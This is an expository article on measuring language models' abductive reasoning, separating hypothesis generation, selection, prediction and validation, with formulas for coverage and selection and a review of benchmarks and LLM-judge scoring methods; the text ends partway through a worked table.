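# Measuring hypothesis generation and hypothesis validation separately in language models' abductive reasoning

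## What abductive reasoning is, and where proposing an explanation ends and testing it begins

Abductive reasoning is reasoning from observations to an explanation of them, as when a mechanic hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust. The conclusion may be false even when every observation is accurate, because other explanations could account for the same facts. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, and philosophers still disagree about whether it covers only proposing explanations or also testing them. Researchers who test large language models disagree about this too, which affects what a model's score means, since a model could be good at proposing explanations and bad at testing them, or the reverse.

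*From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of how language models discover hypotheses (He and Chen, 2025), illustrates abduction with a person who comes home to a wet floor. A pipe may have leaked, or someone may have spilled water, and the wet floor alone doesn't show which. Suppose the person then closes every tap in the house and finds the water meter running. Water is still leaving the supply somewhere, which we would expect if a supply pipe were leaking but not if someone had spilled a glass of water.

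The wet floor is an observation, a fact that needs explaining. The leak and the spill are hypotheses, proposed explanations that would make the observation expected if they were true. The meter reading is also an observation, but it serves as discriminating evidence because the two hypotheses imply different readings.

### Peirce's schema and his three stages of inquiry

Peirce gave abduction a logical form in a lecture of 1903, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

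- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there are grounds for suspecting that A is true.

If C is the wet floor and A is the leaking pipe, the conclusion is that one may suspect a leak. The argument works just as well if A is the spill, so the schema allows both hypotheses without ranking them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* summarises Peirce's view that abduction supplies explanatory hypotheses, while deduction and induction are used to test them. Deduction derives testable consequences from the hypotheses, and induction reaches a verdict that depends on how many of those consequences turn out to be true. "Induction" here means testing a hypothesis against experience, which is narrower than the everyday sense of generalising from cases.

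He described the order of events more fully in a 1908 manuscript, transcribed on FromThePage as *MS 841 (1908)*. The first stage begins when something surprises the inquirer and ends with an estimate of how plausible the resulting conjecture is. That estimate can range from treating the conjecture as a question worth asking to an uncontrollable inclination to believe it. In the second stage, the inquirer starts from the hypothesis instead of the phenomena and collects the consequences that experience would show if the hypothesis were true. In the third stage, the inquirer compares those consequences with experience and judges whether the hypothesis is about right, needs "some inessential modification", or must be rejected.

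In another draft on FromThePage, Peirce added that the inquirer must have chosen the proposition to be tested beforehand, or else the reasoning "degenerates into Retroduction", one of his names for abduction. In the wet floor example, suppose the person notices the floor and the running meter together, and only then thinks of a leaking pipe. The meter reading helped suggest the hypothesis, so it is no surprise that the two agree. If the person thinks of the pipe first and then reads the meter, the meter could have been still, which would have counted against the hypothesis. The reading favours the leak over the spill in either order, but it tests the leak hypothesis only if the hypothesis came first.

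### The dispute over what Peirce meant

Peirce himself used the term "abduction" less consistently than these stages suggest. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) note that he called it the "process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" in one place and the "process of choosing a hypothesis" in another. They report that most scholars consider forming hypotheses the core of abduction, which fits Peirce's claim that it is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas.

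Harry Frankfurt raised a difficulty with that reading in 1958, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second premise. Anyone who can write "if a pipe had leaked, a wet floor would be a matter of course" has already thought of the pipe, so the schema cannot describe how they came up with the idea. Peirce had noticed this himself. Right after giving the schema in his 1903 lecture, he said that nobody can infer A abductively until its whole content is present in the premise. Frankfurt also rejected the view that abduction selects which hypotheses are worth investigating, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact and abduction would rule out too few of them. Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doubts this second objection because far fewer hypotheses explain a fact satisfactorily than may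 entail it.

Scholars still disagree along these lines. Campos, in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's inference to the best explanation*, reads Peirce as explaining how people generate hypotheses. In the Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, abduction covers both generating hypotheses and selecting some for further scrutiny. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, also includes selection, but insists that this means selecting what to test.

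That last point is probably the most useful part of the debate for anyone designing an evaluation. Choosing a hypothesis to test is different from choosing one to believe. The person with the wet floor may check for a leak first because reading a meter takes a minute, even though they think a spill is more likely. This fits Peirce's conditions for a good hypothesis in the lecture section *Pragmatism*. He requires that it explain the facts and be open to experimental test, but not that it be the most likely candidate. The benchmark questions "which hypothesis would you pursue?" and "which hypothesis is true?" can therefore sometimes have different right answers.

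### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, which Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. This means inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. In a passage quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, Harman expected this comparison to depend on considerations such as which hypothesis is simpler, is more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc. Textbooks compress the idea into a rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ, infer the truth of whichever Hᵢ best explains E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states this rule and then criticises it.

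The rule does not require a new observation. Someone who applies it to the wet floor might reason that spills are common and burst pipes are rare, and conclude, without checking the meter, that somebody spilled water.

Harman writes about choosing among candidate explanations but says little about where they come from. Peter Lipton filled this gap by describing two stages, in which the reasoner first generates a limited set of plausible candidates and then selects the best. The selected explanation may still be only "the best of a bad lot", as Bas van Fraassen objected. If rain came in through a window but the person considered only the leak and the spill, they would reach a false conclusion even if they compared the two faultlessly. The rule is reliable only if the best of all possible explanations is usually among those the reasoner thought of, and according to the encyclopedia entry, there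 is no good reason to presume that it is.

New evidence can show that the candidate explanations are a bad lot, meaning that none of them is true, but comparing them with each other again cannot. If the water meter isn't moving and nobody else has been in the house, a reasoner should become less confident in both the leak and the spill, but one asked only to pick the better of the two still has to pick one.

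### Two surveys, two ways of dividing the field

Following Peirce, He and Chen sort research on language models into generation (abduction), application (deduction, or more plainly "prediction") and validation (induction). A fourth group covers work that joins these three in a loop. They reject inference to the best explanation because, they argue, "best" needs extra assumptions that depend on context, and real inquirers rarely reach a best explanation immediately. Instead, inquirers experiment, gather observations and refine their explanations.

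Salimi and colleagues follow Lipton. Their Stage I is hypothesis generation, and their Stage II is hypothesis selection, in which the reasoner evaluates the candidates, perhaps by simplicity, consistency, coherence with background knowledge and predictive power. Deduction is not a separate stage, but a reasoner may use it along the way to check that a candidate entails the data or to derive a testable consequence from it.

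Peirce's division makes testing a separate stage and treats prediction as something that can go wrong by itself. There is evidence that it does. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, which He and Chen cite, language models applied factual rules almost perfectly but did far worse with counterfactual ones, where following the rule leads to an answer that is false in the real world. However, the division has no obvious place for choosing among hypotheses using evidence already in hand. A physician who ranks five diagnoses from one set of findings has finished generating hypotheses but has not yet tested any. This omission matters because, according to Salimi and colleagues, scoring or choosing among several candidates is the most common benchmark format for abduction.

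Lipton's division accommodates nearly all the existing work. Salimi and colleagues adopted it so that researchers could compare a study that has models write explanations with one that has them pick from two. They note that, without a shared definition, some surveys have ranked abduction as the easiest kind of reasoning for language models while others have found models struggling with it. However, Stage II covers both weighing old evidence and responding to new evidence, which are different abilities. The scheme leaves some room for investigation over time, because its unit is the single explanatory step and a longer inquiry is a chain in which such steps alternate with retrieval, deduction, verification and action.

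The surveys differ less in how they classify datasets than in their definitions. ART, a collection of about 20,000 very short stories, gives a model the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between. The model receives no further evidence after it sees the hypotheses. In δ-NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues published in 2020, the model receives a hypothesis and then a new piece of information, and must judge whether the information strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. By Peirce's criterion, only δ-NLI involves testing. Yet He and Chen discuss both datasets under validation, and Salimi and colleagues put both under selection. He and Chen acknowledge that studies of induction alone usually present hypotheses and observations together, with no updating of confidence, and they accept multiple choice as a simplified form of validation. On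 that basis they also include True Detective, a set of 191 long detective puzzles in which the solver has all the clues from the start and picks from four or five explanations.

So readers cannot tell from a benchmark's label in either survey whether the model had to respond to new evidence. It is safer to define each step by what the model receives and what it must return.

### Four steps, defined by input and output

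Let O = {o₁, …, oₙ} be the observations and h a hypothesis. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must also be true. The formulas for generation and prediction are He and Chen's.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Formula | In the wet-floor story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The observations O, with no options supplied | One or more hypotheses | h ⊨ o₁ ∧ … ∧ oₙ | From the wet floor to "a pipe leaked" and "someone spilled water" |
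| Selection | The same O and a set of hypotheses {h₁, …, hₘ} | One hypothesis h*, or a ranking | h* ∈ {h₁, …, hₘ} | Judging a spill likelier because spills are common |
| Prediction | A hypothesis h and a case not yet observed | What h implies for that case | h ⊨ o_new | "If a supply pipe is leaking, the meter will run with the taps closed" |
| Validation | A hypothesis h, the current confidence in it, and evidence e that played no part in forming it | A changed confidence, or rejection | P(h given O) before, P(h given O and e) after | The meter runs: confidence in the leak rises, confidence in the spill falls |

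Taken literally, the entailment formula for generation is too strict. A leaking pipe does not guarantee a wet floor, since the water might run down inside a wall. Ordinarily, a hypothesis leads us to expect the observations only when combined with background knowledge, and even then it often makes them only probable. That knowledge can differ between readers. In He and Chen's example, "Sam is a dragon", a reader with English common sense infers that Sam is dangerous, while a reader with Chinese common sense infers that Sam brings good fortune. A designer who marks one implication as correct assumes a particular set of background knowledge.

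The formula is also too lax. Every statement entails itself, so "the floor is wet" satisfies the condition for explaining the wet floor. Builders of hypothesis generators have had to deal with this problem. For example, He and Chen describe a pipeline by Yang and colleagues in which one module checks that a hypothesis does more than copy its context and another checks that it is not trivial.

To predict what a hypothesis implies, a model must reason as if the hypothesis were true, whether or not it is. Suppose a model has to work out what the spill hypothesis implies for the meter, and it answers "running" because it is relying on the leak hypothesis instead. The meter is in fact running, but the answer is still wrong because a spill alone implies a still meter. He and Chen explain that a reasoner whose deductions are unreliable can overlook a real contradiction and keep a false hypothesis,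 or discard a true one.

Validation compares confidence in the same hypothesis before and after new evidence. The running meter makes the spill a less credible explanation of the wet floor. It doesn't rule out a spill, since somebody may have dropped a glass of water in a house that also has a leak under the garden. How much less credible the spill becomes depends on how strongly each hypothesis predicted the reading.

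### When new evidence changes the hypothesis itself

Validation and generation are hard to tell apart when a reasoner responds to new evidence by rewording the hypothesis. He and Chen discuss an observer who has seen 99 swans in Texas, all of them white, and believes that all swans are white. The observer then sees a black swan in New York. If the observer revises the belief to "almost all swans are white", He and Chen count this as induction, because only the level of confidence has changed and the observer has added no new explanatory idea. If the observer proposes that the colour of swans depends on their habitat, or that all swans in Texas are white, they count it as abduction, because the hypothesis is new.

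The example is helpful, but it conflates the proportion of swans that are white with confidence in the claim that all swans are white. He and Chen restate the weakened claim as "Swans are (99%) white", where the figure is a proportion of swans. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", so confidence in that claim should fall to zero. "Almost all swans are white" is strictly a different claim. Peirce's terms fit this case better, since his third stage allows for an inessential modification, and the 1908 manuscript describes a gradual induction that re-estimates "the proportion of truth in the Hypothesis" with every new instance.

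An evaluator still has to decide which modifications are inessential. The habitat hypothesis is an easy case because it names a factor that the old claim never mentioned. "All swans in Texas are white" is harder because it adds no cause and only narrows the claim to the region where it has held so far, so one could reasonably call it a repair. The evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the model how confident it now is in the original sentence exactly as worded and, separately, what, if anything, it would replace that sentence with. The confidence judgment is part of validation, while proposing a replacement is part of generation because the new claim has not yet been tested.

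## Why one accuracy score cannot separate the steps

Evaluations of abductive reasoning usually report end-to-end accuracy, the share of tasks whose final answer is correct. A model that often proposes the true explanation but then chooses another can get the same score as a model that rarely proposes it but nearly always chooses it when it does.

### Three unknowns in one equation

Suppose that every task has one true hypothesis and that a model may propose several hypotheses before it gives a final answer. Its accuracy then depends on three quantities:

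- c is coverage, the share of tasks in which the true hypothesis is among those the model proposed.
- s is the chance that the model settles on the true hypothesis once it has proposed it.
- g is the chance that the model gets credit for its answer on a task where it never proposed the true hypothesis.

Adding up the two ways of getting credit gives

accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·g

Accuracy alone gives an evaluator one equation with three unknowns. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive an equation of the same form from the law of total probability, for small language models that write several candidate answers from which a separate selector picks one. The formula leaves out the case where a model proposes the true hypothesis, drops it and still gets credit for something else. Where this can happen, s has to mean the chance of credit on covered tasks, which is how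 Ma and colleagues define their equivalent of s.

Of two imaginary models, the broad one proposes the true hypothesis on 90% of tasks but selects it in only half of those cases. The narrow one proposes it on 50% of tasks and selects it in 90% of those cases.

| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Settling on the truth once proposed, s | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy if g = 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
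| Accuracy if g = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

If neither model ever gets credit without the true hypothesis, they tie at 0.45. If g is 0.2, the narrow model leads by eight points, even though its proposals and choices haven't changed. It gains more because it misses the true hypothesis on five times as many tasks, and each miss is a chance for undeserved credit. About 18% of its credited answers (0.10 out of 0.55) lack the true hypothesis, compared with about 4% of the broad model's.

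If an evaluator knows that g is zero, a score of 0.45 means that c and s are both at least 0.45, because a product of two proportions cannot exceed either of them. If g is unknown, the evaluator cannot draw this conclusion, because a model that never proposes the true hypothesis would also score 0.45 if g were 0.45.

Anyone trying to improve a model needs to know which step failed. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that make many model calls on one problem and store the results. A run in which no stored proof is correct gets the same score as a run in which the agent stored a correct proof but submitted a flawed revision of it. The paper calls a failure "coverage-bound" if no correct solution ever appeared and "selection-bound" if one appeared but the agent didn't submit it. These agents can submit only something they have stored, so g is zero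 and accuracy is c·s.

When g is zero, the broad and narrow models each fail 55 of every 100 tasks. For the broad model, 10 of those failures are coverage-bound and 45 are selection-bound, so perfect selection would double its score to 0.9. For the narrow model, 50 are coverage-bound and 5 are selection-bound, so perfect selection would raise its score only to 0.5.

Real models can resemble the broad one. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had models predict a particular person's stance. Prompted to give several answers with a probability for each, Gemini Flash produced nearly four different stances per task. The right one was among them 73.2% of the time, but the model selected it in only 34.8% of those cases, compared with 25% for a random pick from four. Multiplying 73.2% by 34.8% gives an accuracy of about 25%. When the model answered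 directly, its coverage was less than half as high, but its accuracy was higher.

### What an evaluator would have to measure

The most direct way to separate the steps is to have the model list its hypotheses before it answers, and then mark which lists contain the true one. The share of lists that contain it is c. Among those tasks, the share in which the model settles on the true hypothesis is s. Among the remaining tasks, the share of credited answers is g. All three come from a single run, and the accuracy must equal cs + (1 − c)g.

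An evaluator who has measured c and s can calculate g as (accuracy − c·s) / (1 − c). For the narrow model, this gives the correct value, (0.55 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.2. For the broad model, however, the divisor is only 0.1, so an error of one point in c·s shifts g by ten points. Measuring g directly is safer but needs many tasks, since only 10 of every 100 provide information about the broad model's g.

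Values of s are also hard to compare between models, because each model's s is calculated only on the tasks whose true hypothesis it generated. The narrow model's 0.9 comes from 50 of the 100 tasks, probably the easier ones. Suppose the broad model also covers these 50 tasks and chooses the true hypothesis in 45 of them, as the narrow model does, but fails on all 40 of the harder tasks that only it covers. Its s is then 45 out of 90, or 0.5, although the two models choose equally well on the tasks they share. An evaluator can compare them fairly by calculating s only on the shared tasks or by giving both models the same hypotheses.

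Coverage depends on how many hypotheses a model may propose, so a report of c should include that number. If a model has a chance p of proposing the true hypothesis on each independent attempt, then k attempts cover it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula has to be applied to each task separately, because p can differ between tasks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the other half. Two attempts still cover only half the tasks, but using the average p of 0.5 in the formula would wrongly give three quarters.

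An evaluator also has to decide what counts as proposing a hypothesis. Ma and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question for which a system produced eight candidates. Three contained no readable answer, three gave A, one gave F, and one gave the correct answer, J. A majority vote returned A. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Ma and colleagues completed unfinished candidates and put answers into the required format, which raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2% without retraining either the generator or the selector. The original score had therefore counted some problems of presentation as failures. An evaluator who marks explanations must likewise decide whether a half-written hypothesis counts.

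For some tasks, nobody can measure coverage. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) leaves coverage undefined for agents that consider several plans and carry out one, because the other plans produce no result to grade. Coverage is easier to measure for explanations, because an evaluator who knows the true cause can grade a hypothesis that the model never acted on.

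### How the steps came to share a score

He and Chen argue that the literature often conflates generating hypotheses with validating them. They blame the notion of inference to the best explanation, because they consider "best" too vague. The comparison that leads to the best hypothesis stays implicit, and nobody scores it separately. A benchmark that scores only whether the model's best explanation is right therefore measures something close to the product c·s, rather than c or s on its own.

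Leaving "best" undefined also makes s depend on who marks the answers. He and Chen cite a 2020 dataset in which five annotators judged the plausibility of handwritten hypotheses and disagreed about 62% of 1,365 explanations. If two evaluators independently wrote reference answers for such material, the same model outputs could easily receive two different values of s.

Newer benchmarks have answered part of this criticism. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tests eight language models on 27 datasets, with generation and selection as separate tasks, and finds that models do much better when they can pick from options. But a separate generation task doesn't measure generation alone if the model submits only one explanation. The model may have thought of the right explanation and rejected it, so accuracy still depends on both c and s. In the selection task, the benchmark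 supplies the true hypothesis, so accuracy equals s, although that figure includes lucky picks.

### Right answers without the right hypothesis

In some benchmarks, a model answers a question that should require it to form a hypothesis, but it is not asked to state the hypothesis. A correct answer is taken as evidence that it formed one. He and Chen give this example: Lily is a swan and is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan. What colour is Greg? The expected answer is "white", reached through a hypothesis such as "all swans are white" or "most swans are white".

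A model can say "white" without forming any hypothesis from these observations. It may remember from its training data that swans are white, or guess, with an even chance of being right if it sticks to the two colours in the puzzle. It may also notice that Greg shares a label with Lily and copy Lily's colour. Citing memorisation and guessing, He and Chen conclude that success on such questions is not reliable evidence that a model can generate hypotheses. In the formula, g is high and nobody has measured it. Making Lily a green swan and Bernhard white would stop a model from succeeding by memory, but copying Lily's colour would still work.

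Experiments suggest that models do copy in this way. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models five examples of a hidden rule that transforms lists of three numbers. They then asked either for the rule or for the result of applying it to a new list. GPT-4o stated the rule correctly in 41% of cases but transformed the new list correctly in 68%. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

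Li and colleagues found that models did better when one of the examples resembled the new case. Suppose the rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the last two. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] may work out that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7] by adjusting the example slightly, without knowing the rule, but this works only when the new case is close to an example.

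To check whether the new-list question was just easier to guess, Li and colleagues altered one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both questions, which suggests it had not been guessing at either. The gap between the two questions in these two-year-old models shows that accuracy on new cases is a poor substitute for checking the hypothesis itself. It does not prove that the models had no rule, because a model may be able to follow a rule it cannot put into words.

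Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models and people to give both the rule and the answer for puzzles from ConceptARC. Each puzzle demonstrates a transformation with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver applies it to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on a pattern the designers had not intended. For people, the figure was about 7%, though the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

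In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to produce the correct grid, so an accuracy score would count it the same as the intended rule.

With images instead of text, the error was reversed, and accuracy understated how often models found the intended rule. The model o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. One difficulty was working out the size of the grid from the picture. These models often had the right hypothesis but failed to apply it correctly, which is a failure of prediction. Whenever the final answer is a prediction and not the hypothesis itself, the accuracy score s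 combines the chance of settling on the right hypothesis with the chance of applying it correctly. Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to find hypotheses, and the score alone does not show which.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

A wrong answer also does not show whether the model never retrieved the correct hypothesis or considered it and chose another, as the *AbductionBench* paper points out.

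One of its examples shows the second kind of failure. In a detective puzzle about a missing signed book, the culprit is Uncle Ezra, but GPT-5.6-Luna answered Rusty. In its written reasoning, the model considered a decoy scheme of Ezra's, but dismissed him after it judged that the scheme explained the first theft and not the disappearance of the real book. The puzzle listed the suspects, so the model did not have to come up with Ezra's name, but a model that writes its own explanations can discard a correct one in the same way.

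Salimi and colleagues also used an LLM judge (a language model that assesses other models' output) to check the reasoning traces of three models step by step. The judge classified the true hypothesis as under consideration in 36% of the steps in traces that ended correctly and 16% of the steps in traces that ended wrongly. So the true hypothesis comes up in some failed attempts.

We cannot work out how many from the 16% average, however. The average would be the same if the true hypothesis appeared in about one step out of six in every failed trace, or if it appeared in every step of a sixth of the failed traces and never in the rest. Better choosing could help with all of the failures in the first case, but only a sixth of them in the second. To estimate coverage, an evaluator should measure the share of failed traces that mention the true hypothesis at least once, separating tasks with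 supplied options from the rest. That share would reflect only what the models wrote, which may not match their internal computation.

### What the final score is still good for

A user who asks a model to diagnose a fault mostly wants the right diagnosis and may not care how many others the model considered. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Programmers can test candidate programs, and mathematicians can check formal proofs by computer, but most fields have no sound way to certify a correct answer automatically. In those fields, coverage describes what a model could achieve with a verifier it will not have, and users receive only the answer it selects. End-to-end accuracy is also harder to inflate than coverage, which a model can raise by listing fifty vague hypotheses.

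These are good reasons to keep reporting end-to-end accuracy. It may be all that matters to someone who is choosing between two finished products and tests them on the kind of task they will be used for. But users can sometimes check hypotheses themselves. The person with the wet floor can read the water meter, and a physician can order another test. If users can check every hypothesis on the list, the broad model leads them to the true explanation on 90% of tasks and the narrow model on 50%, even though both scored 0.45.

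Users may also want the explanation behind a result. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, had models diagnose a hidden fault in a simulated gene network and then repair the network. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks at medium difficulty but diagnosed only 55% of them correctly. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a different gene can compensate for the fault. That may satisfy someone who only needs a working network, but a researcher who relied on the diagnoses would be wrong nearly half the time. Their simulation, *LUCA* (2026), requires a model to commit to a diagnosis before it tests a repair. Otherwise a model could try repairs until one worked and infer the diagnosis from that, and the diagnosis score would no longer be separate from the repair score.

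He and Chen want researchers to distinguish the steps, but they also warn against testing them in isolation. They criticise a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that evaluated every kind of reasoning but tested each one separately. In their view, the study therefore failed to assess whether models can really learn rules. In a real inquiry, a reasoner's hypotheses affect what evidence it looks for, and that evidence affects which hypotheses it proposes next.

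In the gene-network experiments, the seven models diagnosed correctly 9% to 58% of the time when each ran its own experiments, and 37% to 77% of the time when all of them read the same record of experiments. Sharing one record narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 49 points to 40, so a model's score when it runs its own experiments reflects both the evidence it gathers and how well it reasons from that evidence. Extra candidates can improve coverage but may also lead an imperfect selector away from a correct answer it would otherwise have picked.

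So c and s are not fixed properties of a model. Suppose the broad model picks the truth 90% of the time from options a benchmark supplies, but only 50% of the time from its own hypotheses, perhaps because its own are more alike. Multiplying its coverage of 0.9 by the benchmark result would predict an accuracy of 0.81, when the model really scores 0.45. He and Chen's warning is therefore a reason not to combine scores from separate tests. The formula is still exact when all three quantities come from the same run. Isolated tests can still help explain why s is low, and a gap as large as the one between 0.81 and 0.45 would suggest that the model's own list of hypotheses is part of the problem.

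The assumption of a single true hypothesis is harder to defend. Before anyone reads the water meter, a leak and a spill both explain the wet floor, so a benchmark that accepts only the leak would mark a reasonable answer wrong. Claude's odd rule about the least frequent values raises a similar problem because it fitted every demonstration. Beger and colleagues call such rules different from the ones the designers intended, but not incorrect.

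*HypoSpace* (2025) uses tasks in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and scores how much of the full set a model recovers. Letting models propose three times as many hypotheses as the set contained did not reliably improve recovery, and some models just produced more duplicates or more invalid hypotheses. A benchmark with one reference explanation could not detect that a model recovers only part of the set. *GEAR* (2025) uses no reference explanations and scores a set of hypotheses by whether each explains the observations, whether those that do make meaningful predictions for unseen cases, and how varied the predictions are. Because it needs no reference, this method works even when nobody knows the true explanation, but it cannot show that a model has found it.

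When several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, c can be redefined as the share of acceptable hypotheses that the model proposed. There is no equally simple replacement for s, because the evidence doesn't favor any one of them, and a model that leaves the question open does better than one that picks. The original formula applies only when the cause is known, either because the designers planted it, as in the gene networks, or because someone has since established it.

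## Scoring the explanations a model proposes

An evaluator who scores generation alone must decide which of a model's hypotheses deserve credit. The evaluator can compare them with a reference explanation, ask a language model to judge them, ask people to rate them, or compute a property such as whether they fit the observations. Each method credits some bad hypotheses or rejects some good ones.

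### Similarity to a reference explanation

The easiest method to run measures how closely a hypothesis matches the wording of the reference explanation. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. Suppose the reference for the wet floor is "a pipe under the sink leaked". The hypothesis "a pipe under the sink froze" shares five of its six words with the reference, while "plumbing let water escape" shares none, though it means nearly the same thing as the reference.

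A better measure of meaning would help with the paraphrase, but it would still reject "someone spilled water". He and Chen repeat the criticism that BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are poorly suited to open-ended generation because they assume a single correct answer.

Some benchmarks compare predictions instead of wording. A hypothesis passes if it gives the same outputs as the reference on a set of test inputs, so paraphrasing the reference doesn't lower the score. However, a model still loses credit if its hypothesis fits all the observations the model was given but gives a different output from the reference on a test input.

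*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores hypotheses without a reference on seven real-world tasks, such as predicting which of two tweets people will share more. It gives the generated hypotheses to a language model, asks the model to predict the outcomes of held-out cases, and uses its accuracy as the score. This rewards hypotheses that hold up on new cases, but the score also depends on how well the predicting model applies them. A model that can already predict which tweets will be popular might do well even with a useless hypothesis. Comparing its accuracy with and without the hypothesis would show how much the hypothesis contributed.

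The benchmark also has five synthetic domains, where the designers planted the true hypotheses. Across four models and six methods of generating hypotheses, the best combination recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses in the simplest datasets, but only 38.8% as difficulty increased.

### What a judge adds to the score

An LLM judge can recognise paraphrases and accept good explanations that the benchmark's designers never thought of, but it has to determine on its own whether a hypothesis is acceptable. If the judge has facts that the model lacked, it is validating the hypothesis, which is the step the evaluator wanted to keep out of the score. If it has only the same observations, its task is closer to selection. In both cases, its mistakes affect the generation score.

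Let q be the share of a model's hypotheses that are really acceptable. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts an acceptable hypothesis, and b the chance that it accepts an unacceptable one. Then

measured score = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose two models each generate hypotheses of which 40% are acceptable, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The judge also wrongly accepts 20% of the bad hypotheses from the first model, which writes plainly, and 40% of those from the second, which writes more persuasively. The plain model scores 0.48 and the persuasive one 0.60, although they are equally good at generating hypotheses.

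*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence on how such judges behave. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases drawn from research papers, accident investigations, company filings and reports on IT failures. GPT-5.4 prepared the background facts for each case and left out the conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses, with either a plan for testing them or supporting evidence. A judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs, reading each pair in both orders, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings.

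Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the top three places. The reference explanations, which GPT-5.4 had extracted from the original documents, were included anonymously and ranked fourth. The judge saw the same facts as the models and could not check which hypotheses were true, so the ranking does not show that the three models propose better hypotheses than the experts did. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a second judge, the reference explanations ranked seventh.

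The two judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons, but their overall rankings had a correlation of 0.92. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a preference that both judges share, such as one for polished prose, would not. A judge like this may be adequate for ranking models, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular list contains an acceptable hypothesis, which an evaluator must know to measure coverage.

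The rankings also depend on how the judge is asked to score the answers. When Seed 2.0 Pro rated each answer separately on a five-point scale, the average scores of all 31 entries (most models entered twice, with and without a set of analytic techniques) fell between 4.00 and 4.85. The reference explanations rose from eighth place to first, and 28 of the 31 entries changed rank.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. In financial analysis, the rankings of models based on each were almost identical (Kendall's τ of 0.97, where 1 means the same order). In biomedical science, τ was 0.53, so the two rankings put roughly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders.

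The *GEAR* paper objects that human ratings are expensive, hard to reproduce, and dependent on the raters' expertise and instructions. But people can agree fairly well when the question is narrow. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked three annotators which of three hypotheses best and most concisely explained some observations. Over 100 questions, their agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters of open-ended explanations usually have neither the definite criterion nor the short list of options that these annotators had.

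### GEAR: scoring hypotheses by their predictions

GEAR treats each hypothesis as a small program that takes an input and returns a prediction, so it needs no references or judges. An observation is an input paired with its output. The evaluator runs every hypothesis on a collection of inputs called the sample space S.

The first measure, consistency, is whether a hypothesis f returns the right output for every observation the model saw. The second, generalizability, is the share of inputs in S for which f returns a meaningful prediction. For example, if the observations are that 1, 10 and 100 each give the output 1, a lookup table containing only these three pairs is consistent but predicts nothing else. Reversing the digits is also consistent, since 100 becomes 001, and so is the rule "always answer 1". Both also make predictions for other inputs.

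The remaining two measures concern the diversity of a set of m consistent hypotheses. Write P_f for the set of all input–prediction pairs that f produces on S. Then

γ = |P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ| / |S|

is the average number of different predictions per input. For two hypotheses, the Jaccard distance is the share of their combined predictions that they do not have in common:

d(fᵢ, fⱼ) = 1 − |Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Pⱼ|

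β is the average of this distance over all pairs of hypotheses in the set:

β = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ d(fᵢ, fⱼ), summed over all i < j

The paper works through an example with three inputs and two hypotheses.

| Input | Prediction of f₁ | Prediction of f₂ | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

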